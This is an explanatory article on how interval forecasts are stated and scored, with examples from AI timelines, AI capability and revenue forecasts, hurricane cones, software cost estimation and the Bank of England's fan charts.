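# Calibration of interval forecasts for AI timelines, capability progress and revenue

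## What does a forecast interval claim?

A forecast interval is a range for an unknown future quantity or date, stated with the probability that the outcome will fall inside it, such as "between 5 and 20 billion dollars, with 80% probability". A point forecast, such as "about 10 billion dollars", doesn't indicate how far off it might be. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) state intervals mostly for what AI systems will be able to do by some date, when a system will reach some level of ability (AI timelines), and AI companies' revenue. The time between making a forecast and its outcome is the horizon. Intervals usually widen with the horizon, so on a chart they form a cone of uncertainty, much like the one on the hurricane maps that the National Weather Service (2022) explains to the public.

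Statisticians often call a forecast interval a prediction interval. In *Prediction Intervals*, Chatfield (1998) describes it as an upper and lower limit between which the forecaster expects the future value to lie with a prescribed probability, and insists that a forecast should state when it was made and its horizon. Without the probability, nobody can grade the range afterwards, because any outcome is compatible with it.

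The limits of a forecast interval are normally quantiles. A quantile is the value below which the outcome falls with a stated probability, such as 10% for the 10th percentile, 50% for the median or 90% for the 90th percentile. The 10th and 90th percentiles bound an 80% interval, with a 10% chance that the outcome falls below it and a 10% chance that it falls above. Published forecasts often give the quantiles and leave the reader to work out the interval. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert gave a 25% chance that top AI companies would be worth $13 million or less per employee in 2026, and a 25% chance of $21 million or more. That makes $13–21 million a 50% interval, and an expert who holds it sees a 50% chance that the outcome will fall outside it.

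### Ten bakeries

Suppose ten bakeries each sell about 100 loaves a day, and three forecasters each give an 80% interval for tomorrow's sales at each bakery. Ana gives 80 to 120 every time, Ben 90 to 110, and Carla 60 to 100. The next day the bakeries sell 72, 84, 91, 95, 99, 103, 108, 112, 117 and 131 loaves.

| Forecaster | 80% interval | Outcomes inside | Outcomes below | Outcomes above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
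| Ana | 80–120 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 90–110 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Carla | 60–100 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Coverage is the share of stated intervals that contained the outcome: 80% for Ana, 50% for Ben and Carla. Calibration is agreement between the stated probability and coverage over many forecasts. Over only ten, the two can differ by chance. If the ten outcomes are independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster giving 80% intervals has a 30% chance of scoring exactly eight out of ten, an 11% chance of scoring ten, and a 3% chance of scoring five or fewer. One day's results therefore suggest that Ben and Carla are miscalibrated, but don't establish that Ana is well calibrated.

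Ben and Carla have the same coverage for different reasons. Ben's centre is about right, but his intervals are half as wide as they should be. Giving intervals that are too narrow for their stated probability is called overprecision. Carla's intervals are as wide as Ana's but sit 20 loaves too low, which is bias. Ben has to widen his intervals. Carla can reach eight out of ten by moving hers up 20 loaves, which keeps their width at 40. She could also widen them around her old centre, but they would then have to run from about 47 to 113, a width of 66.

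A single miss doesn't show whether a forecaster's intervals are too narrow or biased. The bakery that sold 112 loaves was above both Ben's interval and Carla's, and you can't tell from that outcome alone which of them was too confident and which was aiming low. Ana also missed twice, at 72 and 131, but she did nothing wrong, because an 80% interval should miss one time in five. The two faults can be distinguished only over many forecasts, where too many misses on both sides suggest that the intervals are too narrow and misses mostly on one side suggest bias. Even then, the count can mislead if the outcomes move together. If a street festival had doubled sales at all ten bakeries, each forecaster would have missed ten times because of one event. AI forecasts that all depend on the same underlying trend have this weakness.

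Good coverage can also hide bias. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes a master forecaster who assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are too high, another's are too low, and the third's are too wide. Pooled, the forecasts look almost perfectly calibrated, off by about a third of a percentage point at most, although no student issued a correct one. A record that mixes AI topics forecast too low with topics forecast too high could show good coverage in the same way.

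Calibration alone is also fairly easy to achieve. Gneiting and colleagues describe a forecaster who ignores today's weather and always issues the long-run climate as the forecast. In their setup, this forecaster's 80% intervals cover 80% of outcomes, as an ideal forecaster's do, but are about 40% wider. The ideal forecaster's intervals are therefore sharper, where sharpness means how narrow the intervals are, whatever their coverage. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so anyone can measure it before any outcome is known, whereas calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) points out that a forecast that puts all its probability on one number is perfectly sharp and probably badly calibrated. Gneiting and colleagues propose making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

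People use an interval's width to decide how much to hold in reserve. In Chatfield's example, a sales manager deciding how much stock to make loses money on unsold goods if the figure is too high and loses customers if it is too low. *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools* (2026) tested a forecasting method whose 95% intervals contained the actual value only about 66% of the time. It warns that such intervals would misclassify high-risk patients in medical screening and leave banks short of capital and power grids short of reserve capacity.

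### Ranges that resemble forecast intervals

Charts about AI contain shaded bands and error bars of several origins, and readers easily take them all for forecast intervals.

In the usage Chatfield recommends, a confidence interval is for something fixed but unknown, such as the true value behind a measurement taken today. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI testing organisation METR, defines a model's 50% task time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gave a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculated this interval by redrawing the set of test tasks at random many times and recomputing the time horizon each time. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions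 on time horizon results* (2026), such intervals show the uncertainty that comes from which tasks happen to be in the test, and the choice of curve fitted to the results is a further source of uncertainty. More and longer tasks would narrow the interval. A forecast interval for next year's measured time horizon has to allow for both this measurement error and unknown progress.

Unlike a forecast interval, a scenario range carries no probability unless the analyst adds one. The analyst works out a low, a base and a high case by changing the assumptions. METR notes that in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a small research group, changing a single hard-to-measure parameter can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. (The Automated Coder is the group's name for the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its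 coding AI.) The range "2028 to 2050" shows the model's results under different settings, so it looks like a forecast interval but doesn't include how likely those settings are.

Readers can also mistake a single scenario for a confident prediction. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a narrative of rapid AI progress, in April 2025, and several newspapers later wrote as if the group had confidently predicted 2027. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replies that 2027 was a modal year, the single most likely one. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, was later. When the scenario came out, two of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, had medians of 2028 and 2031 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A reader can't work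 out how wide a forecaster's interval is from either a mode or a median.

People probably mistake the spread of a group's medians for a forecast interval more often than they do any other range. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked 59 people in February 2026 for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the job roles in the 2025 economy. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. That range measures how much the respondents disagreed with each other, not how uncertain each of them was. In the comments under the survey, one reader compared it with Kokotajlo's own 10th and 90th percentiles for superintelligence, a more demanding milestone, which were 2027 and 2195. Another commenter replied that one person's beliefs and many people's medians are different kinds of distribution. That is correct, and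 it is also why the narrow range of medians should not reassure anyone. If all 59 had answered 2033, the spread would have been zero, but each of them could still have had an interval of more than a century.

Economists have used surveys that measure both disagreement and uncertainty to check whether one can stand in for the other. *What Does Disagreement Tell Us about Uncertainty?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2015) found a correlation of essentially zero between the two in one-year-ahead inflation forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey from 1999 to 2013. After the financial crisis, the forecasters' own uncertainty stayed nearly 50% above its earlier level, while their disagreement jumped and then fell back. *Five dimensions of the uncertainty–disagreement linkage* (Glas, 2020) extended the data to 2018 and again found that disagreement was generally a poor proxy for uncertainty,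 though the strength of the link depended on the variable, the horizon and the statistic used.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of 339 experts, reports that disagreement between experts and the uncertainty within each expert's own forecast each make up about half of the total variance. The spread of the experts' medians reflects only the disagreement. If the pooled forecast is bell-shaped and well calibrated, an "80% interval" built from the disagreement alone would be about 30% too narrow and would contain the outcome only about 64% of the time.

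### Quantities that grow by multiples

Company revenue, computing power and task time horizons tend to grow by multiples, such as doubling or tripling in a period, rather than by fixed amounts. For such quantities, "10, plus or minus 10" is a poor interval because its lower end is zero while its upper end is only double the centre. Forecasters instead use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal ratios. A factor of two either way from 10 gives an interval of 5 to 20, and a factor of four gives 2.5 to 40. In both intervals, the upper end is farther from 10 in ordinary units, but the two ends differ from 10 by the same factor.

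There is also a statistical reason to use a logarithmic scale. Chatfield notes that forecast errors are often lopsided for economic series that cannot fall below zero and grow steadily, and that the percentage change is what matters for these series. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* shows, for infection counts, that errors on a logarithmic scale are relative errors and also measure the error in the forecast growth rate. If revenue two years out is double the forecast, the yearly growth multiple was about 1.41 times what the forecaster assumed. Switching scales does not change coverage, since the logarithm of an outcome between 5 and 20 lies between the logarithms of 5 and 20. It can change which of two intervals is wider, since 5 to 20 spans fewer units than 100 to 130 but far more doublings.

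### A quantity at a date, or the date of a level

A cone of uncertainty shows two kinds of interval. A vertical slice at a fixed date, such as the end of 2030, gives an interval for the quantity on that date. A horizontal slice at a fixed level gives an interval for the date when the quantity reaches that level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked its panel for both kinds of forecast in April and May 2026. The experts' median forecast for the longest 80% task time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Their median forecast for when a model would reach 8 hours was 2030.

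For a quantity that never falls, such as the best result so far, forecasts of its value and forecasts of when it will reach a value are linked. The chance of reaching 8 hours by the end of 2030 equals the chance that the record is at least 8 hours on that day. The shapes of the intervals still differ. If a quantity most likely doubles twice a year, with an interval from one to three doublings a year, then after two years it will most likely have multiplied by 16, with an interval from 4 to 64. That interval is symmetric on a logarithmic scale. The time it takes to multiply by 16 has a central estimate of two years and an interval from one year and four months to four years, which extends eight months on the early side and two years on the late side. In answer to a reader's question, the AI Futures Project described the same effect in its own forecasts, with later dates spreading the uncertainty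 over more years.

A date interval may have no upper end, because the level may never be reached. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, under a definition based on outperforming professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The expert's quartiles for the date, assuming this happens, were 2039, 2050 and 2065. Someone who holds exactly these views has a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their unconditional median lies between those years. The 90th percentile lies beyond 2100, so an 80% interval from the 10th to the 90th percentile has no upper end this century.

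Forecasters also state date forecasts as probabilities that an event will happen by certain years, which are quantiles in another form. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one author judged the model's probabilities of an Automated Coder too confident and lowered them from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. January 2035 thus went from roughly the 90th percentile to the 80th, and the upper end of an 80% interval moved from about that date to a later one. These figures are also conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible.

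Date intervals are especially sensitive to the growth curve the forecaster assumes. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits several curves to METR's measurements and estimates when the task time horizon will reach 125 years. If the doubling time is constant, the 95% interval runs from June 2031 to October 2033. If the doublings can speed up, it runs from July 2028 to March 2032. The two curves fit the past data equally well, but their intervals overlap by only about nine months. Each interval assumes that its curve is correct, so a forecaster who cannot choose between the curves needs an interval from about 2028 to 2033.

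## Where does the widening cone come from?

Hurricane forecasters, software engineers, futurists and central bankers each developed their own widening cone. The cones look alike, but some people set the width from measured past errors and others set it by judgement. This difference matters when checking whether a cone was right.

### Hurricane tracks

The hurricane cone had little-known forerunners. According to *Is the hurricane forecast cone outdated?* (Puleo, 2021), the Japanese Meteorological Agency used a similar graphic as early as the 1950s, and Charlie Neumann of the US National Hurricane Center published error ellipses for hurricane forecasts in the late 1970s and 1980s, though the public mostly saw points on a map.

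That changed when Bryan Norcross, then a weather broadcaster in Miami, began showing average forecast errors on television. Norcross (2022), in *Hurricane Andrew timeline*, recalls asking Neumann for the agency's average errors at 24, 48 and 72 hours over the winter of 1991–92. He drew a dashed arc on the map for each of those times, as wide as the average error. The arcs first went on air on 19 August 1992, when Tropical Storm Andrew was 1,400 miles from Miami. Most of the tracks within the arcs turned north, and only those on the left-hand side led to South Florida. Andrew came ashore four and a half days later, less than 20 miles from downtown Miami. From 1996, with better graphics software, Norcross's team filled in the outline by hand to make a solid cone.

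The National Hurricane Center began publishing its own cone in 2002 and explains how it is drawn in *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*. Forecasters mark where they expect the center of the storm to be at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. Around each point they draw a circle just large enough to contain two-thirds of the agency's errors at that horizon over the previous five years. The cone is the area the circles sweep out along the track. In 2026 the Atlantic circles have a radius of 39 nautical miles at one day, 95 at three days and 200 (about 370 km) at five days. In the eastern and central North Pacific the five-day radius is only 138 nautical miles, because the agency's recent errors there have been smaller.

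The cone is older than the two-thirds rule. According to the National Hurricane Center's update for the 2026 season, the radius until 2007 was the average error over the previous ten years. Readers of the early maps couldn't tell from an average error what share of outcomes each circle would hold. The share is about 54% if errors are bell-shaped and equally large in every direction. The switch to the 67th percentile made each circle a two-dimensional forecast interval.

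Strictly, the two-thirds figure applies to each circle, not to the cone as a whole. A storm that follows the forecast track but runs half a day ahead of the forecast can be outside the circle for a given hour and still inside the cone.

The agency recalculates the radii every year, so the cone narrows as forecasting improves. The five-day Atlantic radius fell from 213 nautical miles in 2025 to 200 in 2026. But within a season, the width is the same for every storm. Eastern Research Group's *Support for the Cone of Uncertainty Social and Behavioral Science Research Project* (2020), a study for the National Weather Service, points out that the cone is no narrower when the weather models agree closely on a storm's path. The researchers interviewed 12 representatives of six foreign weather services, who were all enthusiastic about a cone whose width would vary with forecasters' confidence. A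 fixed cone can be right two-thirds of the time on average and still be too wide for predictable storms and too narrow for erratic ones.

In the 2026 season the National Hurricane Center also tried a cone made from ellipses instead of circles, and raised the target from 67% to 90%. The ellipses separate errors in the storm's speed from errors in its direction. Henson (2026), in *Check out the brand-new hurricane 'cone of uncertainty' graphics arriving this season*, quotes Robbie Berg, a meteorologist at the agency, who says that by the fourth and fifth days most of the error is in the timing. The trial cone is therefore mainly longer and only slightly wider. The agency says it bases the axes of each ellipse on the 90th percentile of the two kinds of error, and expects the storm's centre to be inside 90% of the time. Whether it will be depends largely on how the agency combines the two errors.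 If they are normally distributed and independent, an ellipse whose axes are simply the two separate 90th percentiles contains only about 74% of outcomes.

### How people read the hurricane cone

The agency has good reason to want a higher percentage. Many people assume that the storm and its damage will stay inside the cone, which researchers call the containment effect. In September 2022, Hurricane Ian hit Florida near Fort Myers, less than 36 hours after the official track had pointed to the Tampa Bay area. Henson describes Ian as one of the most dramatic lessons in this misunderstanding, since its storm surge caused major flooding well to the right of the cone. But the National Weather Service reported that Ian's landfall point had been inside the cone or on its edge throughout. The cone describes only where the center of the storm may go, and a large storm does damage far from its center.

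*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the "Cone of Uncertainty"* (Evans, Broad and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 online survey of 2,847 Florida residents, who were shown a cone and asked four true-or-false questions about it. About 48% wrongly believed that the cone showed every possible path of the storm's centre, and 48% (not necessarily the same people) wrongly believed that forecasters predicted no damage outside it. Only 18% answered all four questions correctly.

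These figures probably overstate how many people hold a firm false belief. The 48% error rate is close to the 50% expected from guessing on a true-or-false question. Some respondents also seem to have paid little attention, since more said they would be most worried by the map's symbol for a tropical depression (29%) than by the one for a major hurricane (26%). The sample was also young, with 60% under 35. Still, if guessing explains so much of the result, very few respondents can have been confident in their reading of the cone.

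Eastern Research Group found similar mistakes in a review of 56 earlier works. Some people read the cone as the area of expected damage. Others think the widening means the storm is growing. Many focus on the line down the middle. During Hurricane Charley in 2004, people watched the line leading to Tampa and overlooked the possible landfalls on either side. The National Hurricane Center took the line off its default map in 2009, but a 2017 official review of Hurricane Matthew found that people still focused on it. It isn't clear that removing the line helps. In one experiment, people who saw a forecast with the line prepared more than those who saw only the cone, even if they lived far from the predicted path.

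Readers tend to treat the edges of a published forecast interval as limits. The outcome should fall outside a 67% interval one time in three, and readers who don't know that will count each miss as a failure.

### Software projects

The software engineer's cone runs in the opposite direction, from wide at the start of a project to narrow towards the end, when there is no time left to forecast. Barry Boehm, an engineer at the defence contractor TRW, published it in a 1981 book and explained the reasoning behind it in a 1984 article, both titled *Software Engineering Economics*. Until a team has fully specified a program, the description fits a range of possible programs with different costs. For example, the team may not know at the outset whether clerks or computer specialists will use the system. The range of costs shrinks as the team settles such questions.

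| What the team has completed | Cost estimate is good to within a factor of | Range for an estimate of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a first concept | 4 | $250,000 to $4 million |
| Feasibility study | 2 | $500,000 to $2 million |
| Requirements specification | 1.5 | $670,000 to $1.5 million |
| Product design specification | 1.25 | $800,000 to $1.25 million |

According to a footnote, Boehm set these ranges "subjectively" and meant them as 80% limits. The stated probability makes them proper forecast intervals, but their width was one experienced engineer's judgement.

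Later writers overlooked the footnote. Leanpub's *The Cone of Uncertainty*, a chapter of a book on folklore in software engineering, traces the citations. In 1990 Luiz Laranjeira described the cone as the empirically validated result of a study, citing the section of the 1981 book that contains the footnote. In 1996 Steve McConnell, whose book made the diagram popular, cited Laranjeira's "research" to support the idea that estimates improve as the software becomes better defined. The chapter's author, who had used the cone to explain the risks of project planning, had also assumed that it came from data.

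Boehm eventually added some data to the diagram, when he, Clark and colleagues redrew it with twelve points in *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes* (1995). Seven points were the actual sizes and efforts of products that different teams had built to the same vague specification. The other five were proposals that contractors had sent to the US Air Force in response to a more thorough specification. These points support the idea that a vague specification leaves room for very different products. They don't test the 80%, because none compares an estimate with the same project's final cost. The spread of the five proposals measures disagreement, like the spread of experts' medians for AGI.

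McConnell's company, Construx, still teaches the cone but explains it differently. *The Cone of Uncertainty* presents the widths as errors that skilled estimators have made, and as the best accuracy anyone can achieve. It attributes better accuracy to luck and worse accuracy to unskilled estimators or poor project control, either of which turns the cone into a "cloud" that lasts until the end of the project. No project record could therefore count against the cone, because these explanations cover errors of any size. Boehm's 80% claim was more useful because project records could have shown it to be wrong.

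In *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, Little (2006) compared the estimated and actual durations of projects at Landmark Graphics, the software company where he worked. The errors followed a lognormal distribution, which is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. The range of uncertainty stayed nearly the same throughout the projects, contrary to the popular reading of the cone, in which the range narrows over time.

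The Shape of Code's *Multiple estimates for the same project* (2021) revisited the Landmark data (882 estimates for 121 projects) and plotted the ratio of actual to estimated size against the share of the project completed. Part of any narrowing in such a plot is arithmetic. Halfway through a project that will take 100 weeks, the team has already spent 50, so nobody can estimate a total below 50, and the outcome can be at most double the estimate. The limit is four times the estimate after a quarter of the project and 1.25 times after four-fifths. This limit forms the upper edge of the plotted cone, and it would fall toward 1 even if managers learned nothing during the project.

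Suppose a manager on that 100-week project always thinks the remaining work will take half as long as it will. At the start, the manager forecasts a total of 50 weeks. In week 50 the forecast is 75 weeks, and in week 90 it is 95. The forecasts approach 100, but in week 90 the manager still underestimates the remaining work by half, just as on the first day. Testing whether forecasters are learning therefore requires comparing their errors on what is still unknown.

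The Landmark data are weak evidence about software projects in general, though they are still a better test than Boehm's twelve points. They come from one company and leave out cancelled projects, which probably include some of the worst forecasts. They also concern duration, whereas Boehm wrote about cost. Managers under pressure to deliver early may have reported the date they were promising rather than the one they believed in.

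### Futurists' cones

Futurists use the cone for planning. Charles Taylor of the US Army War College used a "cone of plausibility" in *Creating Strategic Visions* (1990) to decide which scenarios military planners should consider. The cone widens from the present into the future. It contains the scenarios that a planner can reach from today by a believable chain of causes and effects, and disruptive surprises lie outside it.

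In *Possible Futures, Preferable Futures* (1994), Trevor Hancock and Clement Bezold drew nested cones for possible, plausible and probable futures, and another region for preferable ones. Joseph Voros developed the diagram in *A Generic Foresight Process Framework* (2003), and futurists usually repeat his explanation of the categories. Possible futures include those that would need knowledge nobody has yet, plausible ones fit what people now know about how the world works, and probable ones continue current trends. Preferable futures depend on what people want, so that region isn't a forecast.

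The edges in these diagrams mark changes of category. Even the "probable" cone normally has no percentage on it, and if two analysts put the same scenario on different sides of a line, later events can't show that either was wrong.

Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster in Silicon Valley, brought the idea to business readers in *Six Rules for Effective Forecasting*, which the *Harvard Business Review* published in 2007. The first rule is to define a cone of uncertainty. Saffo treats its breadth as a matter of judgement and advises forecasters to err on the wide side, because drawing the cone too narrowly leaves them open to avoidable surprises. This advice is sensible for a company deciding which possibilities to think about, but it is incomplete as a rule for forecast intervals because it includes no penalty for width. A forecaster who follows it far enough will give intervals so wide that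 they always contain the outcome but tell readers little about it.

### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England has published its inflation forecast as a fan chart since February 1996. Bands of colour spread out from the latest data, darkest around the most likely path, and the whole fan is meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time. To set the width, the Bank's staff started from their forecast errors over the previous ten years. Policymakers then widened or narrowed the fan if they thought the coming years would be more or less uncertain than the past, and could make one side wider if they saw more risk there. The fan chart therefore combines the hurricane forecasters' use of past errors with judgement like Boehm's.

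Because the bands have stated probabilities, economists could check them against outcomes. Kenneth Wallis first did so in *Chi-Squared Tests of Interval and Density Forecasts, and the Bank of England's Fan Charts* (2003). The forecasts for the current quarter were well calibrated. The year-ahead forecasts were less well calibrated because the Bank widened the fans too quickly and gave too much weight to the risk of high inflation. The Bank had been underconfident, which is unusual among forecasters.

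That verdict held for a calm period. In the recession of 2008–09, British output fell much further than the Bank's fans of a year earlier had allowed for. Inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, far above the fans from 2021. Two episodes are too few to settle whether the fans were too narrow overall, but they do show a weakness of any cone built from recent errors. After ten quiet years the recorded errors are small, so the next fan will be too narrow for a crisis unless somebody widens it by hand. Hurricane forecasters have less of this problem because they collect errors from many storms every year.

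Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024 and recommended dropping the fan charts. He found that they had weak conceptual foundations, conveyed little that the Bank couldn't say more directly, and got little public attention. He proposed that the Bank describe the risks in words and publish alternative scenarios, showing, for instance, how it would respond if inflation proved more persistent than expected.

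Scenarios may well be better at explaining policy, which was the review's main concern. They are worse for evaluating forecasts, because a scenario without a probability can't be checked for calibration. Wallis could find that the fans were too wide only because the Bank had said how often the outcome should fall inside each band.

### Which cones can be checked

A cone can be checked if its author sized it from recorded errors, using a rule that others can repeat, or stated how often the outcome should fall inside it. The hurricane cone meets both conditions, as do the statistical cones that researchers have built for technology costs. Boehm's cone meets only the second, which is enough, because a guessed 80% can be checked against project records as easily as a calculated one. The cones of Taylor, Voros and Saffo meet neither condition unless the person drawing one adds a probability. AI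 executives began using the phrase in 2025, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who applied it to the company's future revenue.

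## How is an interval judged once the outcome is known?

The simplest way to grade intervals is to count the hits, as with the ten bakeries. Under the binomial distribution, a well-calibrated forecaster rarely gets five hits or fewer from ten independent 80% intervals, so a count that low is good reason to doubt the intervals.

A high hit count is much weaker evidence, because anyone can get one without knowing the subject. A forecaster can guarantee eight hits in ten by giving eight intervals that run from zero to a quadrillion and two that each contain only one absurd number. *HappyMap* (2023), a paper on calibration methods, uses the same trick to show that a coverage target alone does not limit how long intervals can be.

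Honest forecasters' intervals can also contain the outcome most of the time because they are too wide to be useful. This happened in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026), a paper on models of how people learn, where 98 of 100 intervals contained the outcome.

Checking the average width as well as the coverage doesn't solve the problem. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) simulated a series whose next value is sometimes easy to predict and sometimes hard. It compared three ways of setting 95% intervals, making 100,000 forecasts with each.

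| How the 95% intervals are set | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the true uncertainty at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| The same interval every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| For the smallest average width that keeps 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The interval score in the last column correctly ranks the method in the top row above the one in the bottom row, which looks best on coverage and width alone. The bottom-row method reduces width by shrinking the interval to a single point whenever the next value is hardest to predict, and missing the outcome. Anyone relying on its intervals would get no warning when uncertainty is greatest.

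### The interval score

The interval score, or Winkler score, adds a penalty for misses to the width of the interval:

**score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside)**

Here l and u are the lower and upper ends of the interval, and α is one minus the stated probability. An 80% interval has an α of 0.2, so each unit of distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the interval adds a penalty of 10. The penalty per unit is 4 for a 50% interval and 20 for a 90% interval. An outcome inside the interval adds no penalty. Lower scores are better, although Gneiting and Raftery put a minus sign in front so that higher is better.

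The multiplier is 2/α because that makes reporting the quantiles you believe the best strategy. Raising the upper end of an 80% interval by a small amount adds that amount to the penalty for width, but cuts the penalty for missing by ten times as much whenever the outcome lies above the new end. This improves your expected score as long as the chance of such an outcome is more than 10%, so the best upper end is the 90th percentile. By the same reasoning, the best lower end is the 10th.

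For quantities that grow by multiples, it makes sense to calculate the score on a logarithmic scale. Suppose Dana and Emil each forecast next year's revenue for five companies, and their central estimate is $10 billion every time. Dana's 80% intervals run from $2.5 billion to $40 billion, a factor of four either way. Emil's run from $5 billion to $20 billion, a factor of two either way. Dana's intervals are therefore four doublings wide, and Emil's are two.

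| Actual revenue | Dana's score | Emil's score |
|---|---|---|
| $7 billion | 4 | 2 |
| $10 billion | 4 | 2 |
| $15 billion | 4 | 2 |
| $30 billion | 4 | 2 + 10 × 0.58 = 7.8 |
| $80 billion | 4 + 10 × 1 = 14 | 2 + 10 × 2 = 22 |
| **Average** | **6.0** | **7.2** |

Revenue of $80 billion is one doubling above Dana's upper end and two above Emil's. Dana wins because the penalties for Emil's misses outweigh the benefit of his narrower intervals. If the fifth company had earned $18 billion instead, Emil would have won with an average of 3.2 to Dana's 4.0. A single outcome often decides the ranking when the record is short.

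If the score were calculated in dollars, revenue at half Emil's lower end would add 25 points and revenue at double his upper end would add 200. In doublings, each miss adds 10. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), a test of how well AI models forecast numbers, uses logarithms so that questions with large numbers don't dominate the average. In that test, GPT-5.1's 90% intervals contained slightly fewer outcomes than GPT-5.4's (74.6% against 75.3%), but had a clearly better score because they were more tightly placed. The method can't score a company whose revenue falls to nothing, because zero has no logarithm.

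The question also has to specify the kind of interval that the score rewards. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) shows that the Winkler score suits equal-tailed intervals, which leave the same probability on each side, and that, for the kinds of distribution that matter in practice, no scoring rule reliably rewards a forecaster for stating the shortest interval with a given probability. The two intervals can differ a lot for a lopsided forecast, such as one for the arrival of advanced AI. Asking for the 10th and 90th percentiles instead of "an 80% range" makes it clear that the forecaster should give the equal-tailed interval.

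Scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions. Some quantities are harder to predict than others, so a worse score on AI revenue than on tomorrow's temperature is only weak evidence of less skill.

### Proper scores

Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting website, describes a tempting rule that isn't proper, in which your score is the probability you gave to what happened. This rule rewards exaggeration. If you believe rain has an 80% chance, you can expect 0.68 points for saying 80% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and 0.8 points for saying 100%.

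Gneiting and Raftery show how badly an improper scoring rule can mislead forecasters, using 16,015 records of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest. The forecasts came from five runs of a weather model, and the typical error was about 1.55 times what the spread of the runs implied. They then multiplied the spread by different factors to find which gave the best average score. Under four proper scores, the best factor was between 1.6 and 2.4. Under two improper ones, which reward probability placed on or near the outcome, it was 0.05 and 0.02. Tuning the forecasts with either of those two scores would have cut the width of the intervals, which were already too narrow, by at least 95%.

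### Quantiles and whole distributions

Quantile loss measures the accuracy of one quantile at a time. For a 90th percentile, the loss is 0.9 for each unit the outcome is above the forecast and 0.1 for each unit it is below. The interval score of an 80% interval is ten times the sum of the quantile losses at its two ends. Quantile loss is useful when a forecaster has given only a median or an upper limit.

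The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades a whole distribution. At every possible threshold, it compares the forecast probability that the outcome would be at or below the threshold with what happened (1 if it was, 0 if it wasn't), then adds up the squared differences. For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so graders can use it to compare point forecasts with ranges. Few forecasters publish a whole distribution, but a weighted average of interval scores comes close to the CRPS. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) describes the version that the COVID-19 Forecast Hub planned to use, with a median and 11 intervals from each team.

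The choice of score matters most when the outcome surprises everyone. Bracher and colleagues compare a wide forecast centred on about 60 cases with a narrower one centred on about 80, when the actual count is 190. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome, and it ranks the wide forecast higher because that forecast gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The weighted interval score ranks the narrower forecast higher because its quantiles were closer to 190. Although both scores are proper, they could also rank two AI forecasters differently if both had underestimated a fast year.

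The probability integral transform helps diagnose what is wrong with a set of forecasts. For each forecast, the grader records the percentile at which the outcome landed. Gneiting and colleagues propose plotting these percentiles as a histogram. If the forecasts are calibrated, the bars are about equally high. Tall bars at both ends mean the intervals are too narrow, a hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means the forecasts are biased.

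### How much a short record can show

Even when outcomes are independent, a short record is enough to detect only severe overprecision. The table compares a well-calibrated forecaster with one whose "80%" intervals contain the outcome 60% of the time.

| Number of intervals | Suspiciously few hits | Chance if true coverage is 80% | Chance if true coverage is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 or fewer | 3% | 37% |
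| 20 | 12 or fewer | 3% | 58% |
| 50 | 34 or fewer | 3% | 90% |

With ten intervals, the overprecise forecaster passes the test nearly two-thirds of the time. Catching them reliably takes about 50 intervals, and few people have that many AI interval forecasts with known outcomes.

AI forecasts are also rarely independent. If every pair of n results has a correlation of ρ, their average is as uncertain as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent results, a number called the effective sample size. At a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasts have an effective sample size of about 1.8. Adding more forecasts barely helps, because the effective sample size can't exceed 1/ρ, which is two in this case. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) notes the same limit for repeated answers from an AI model.

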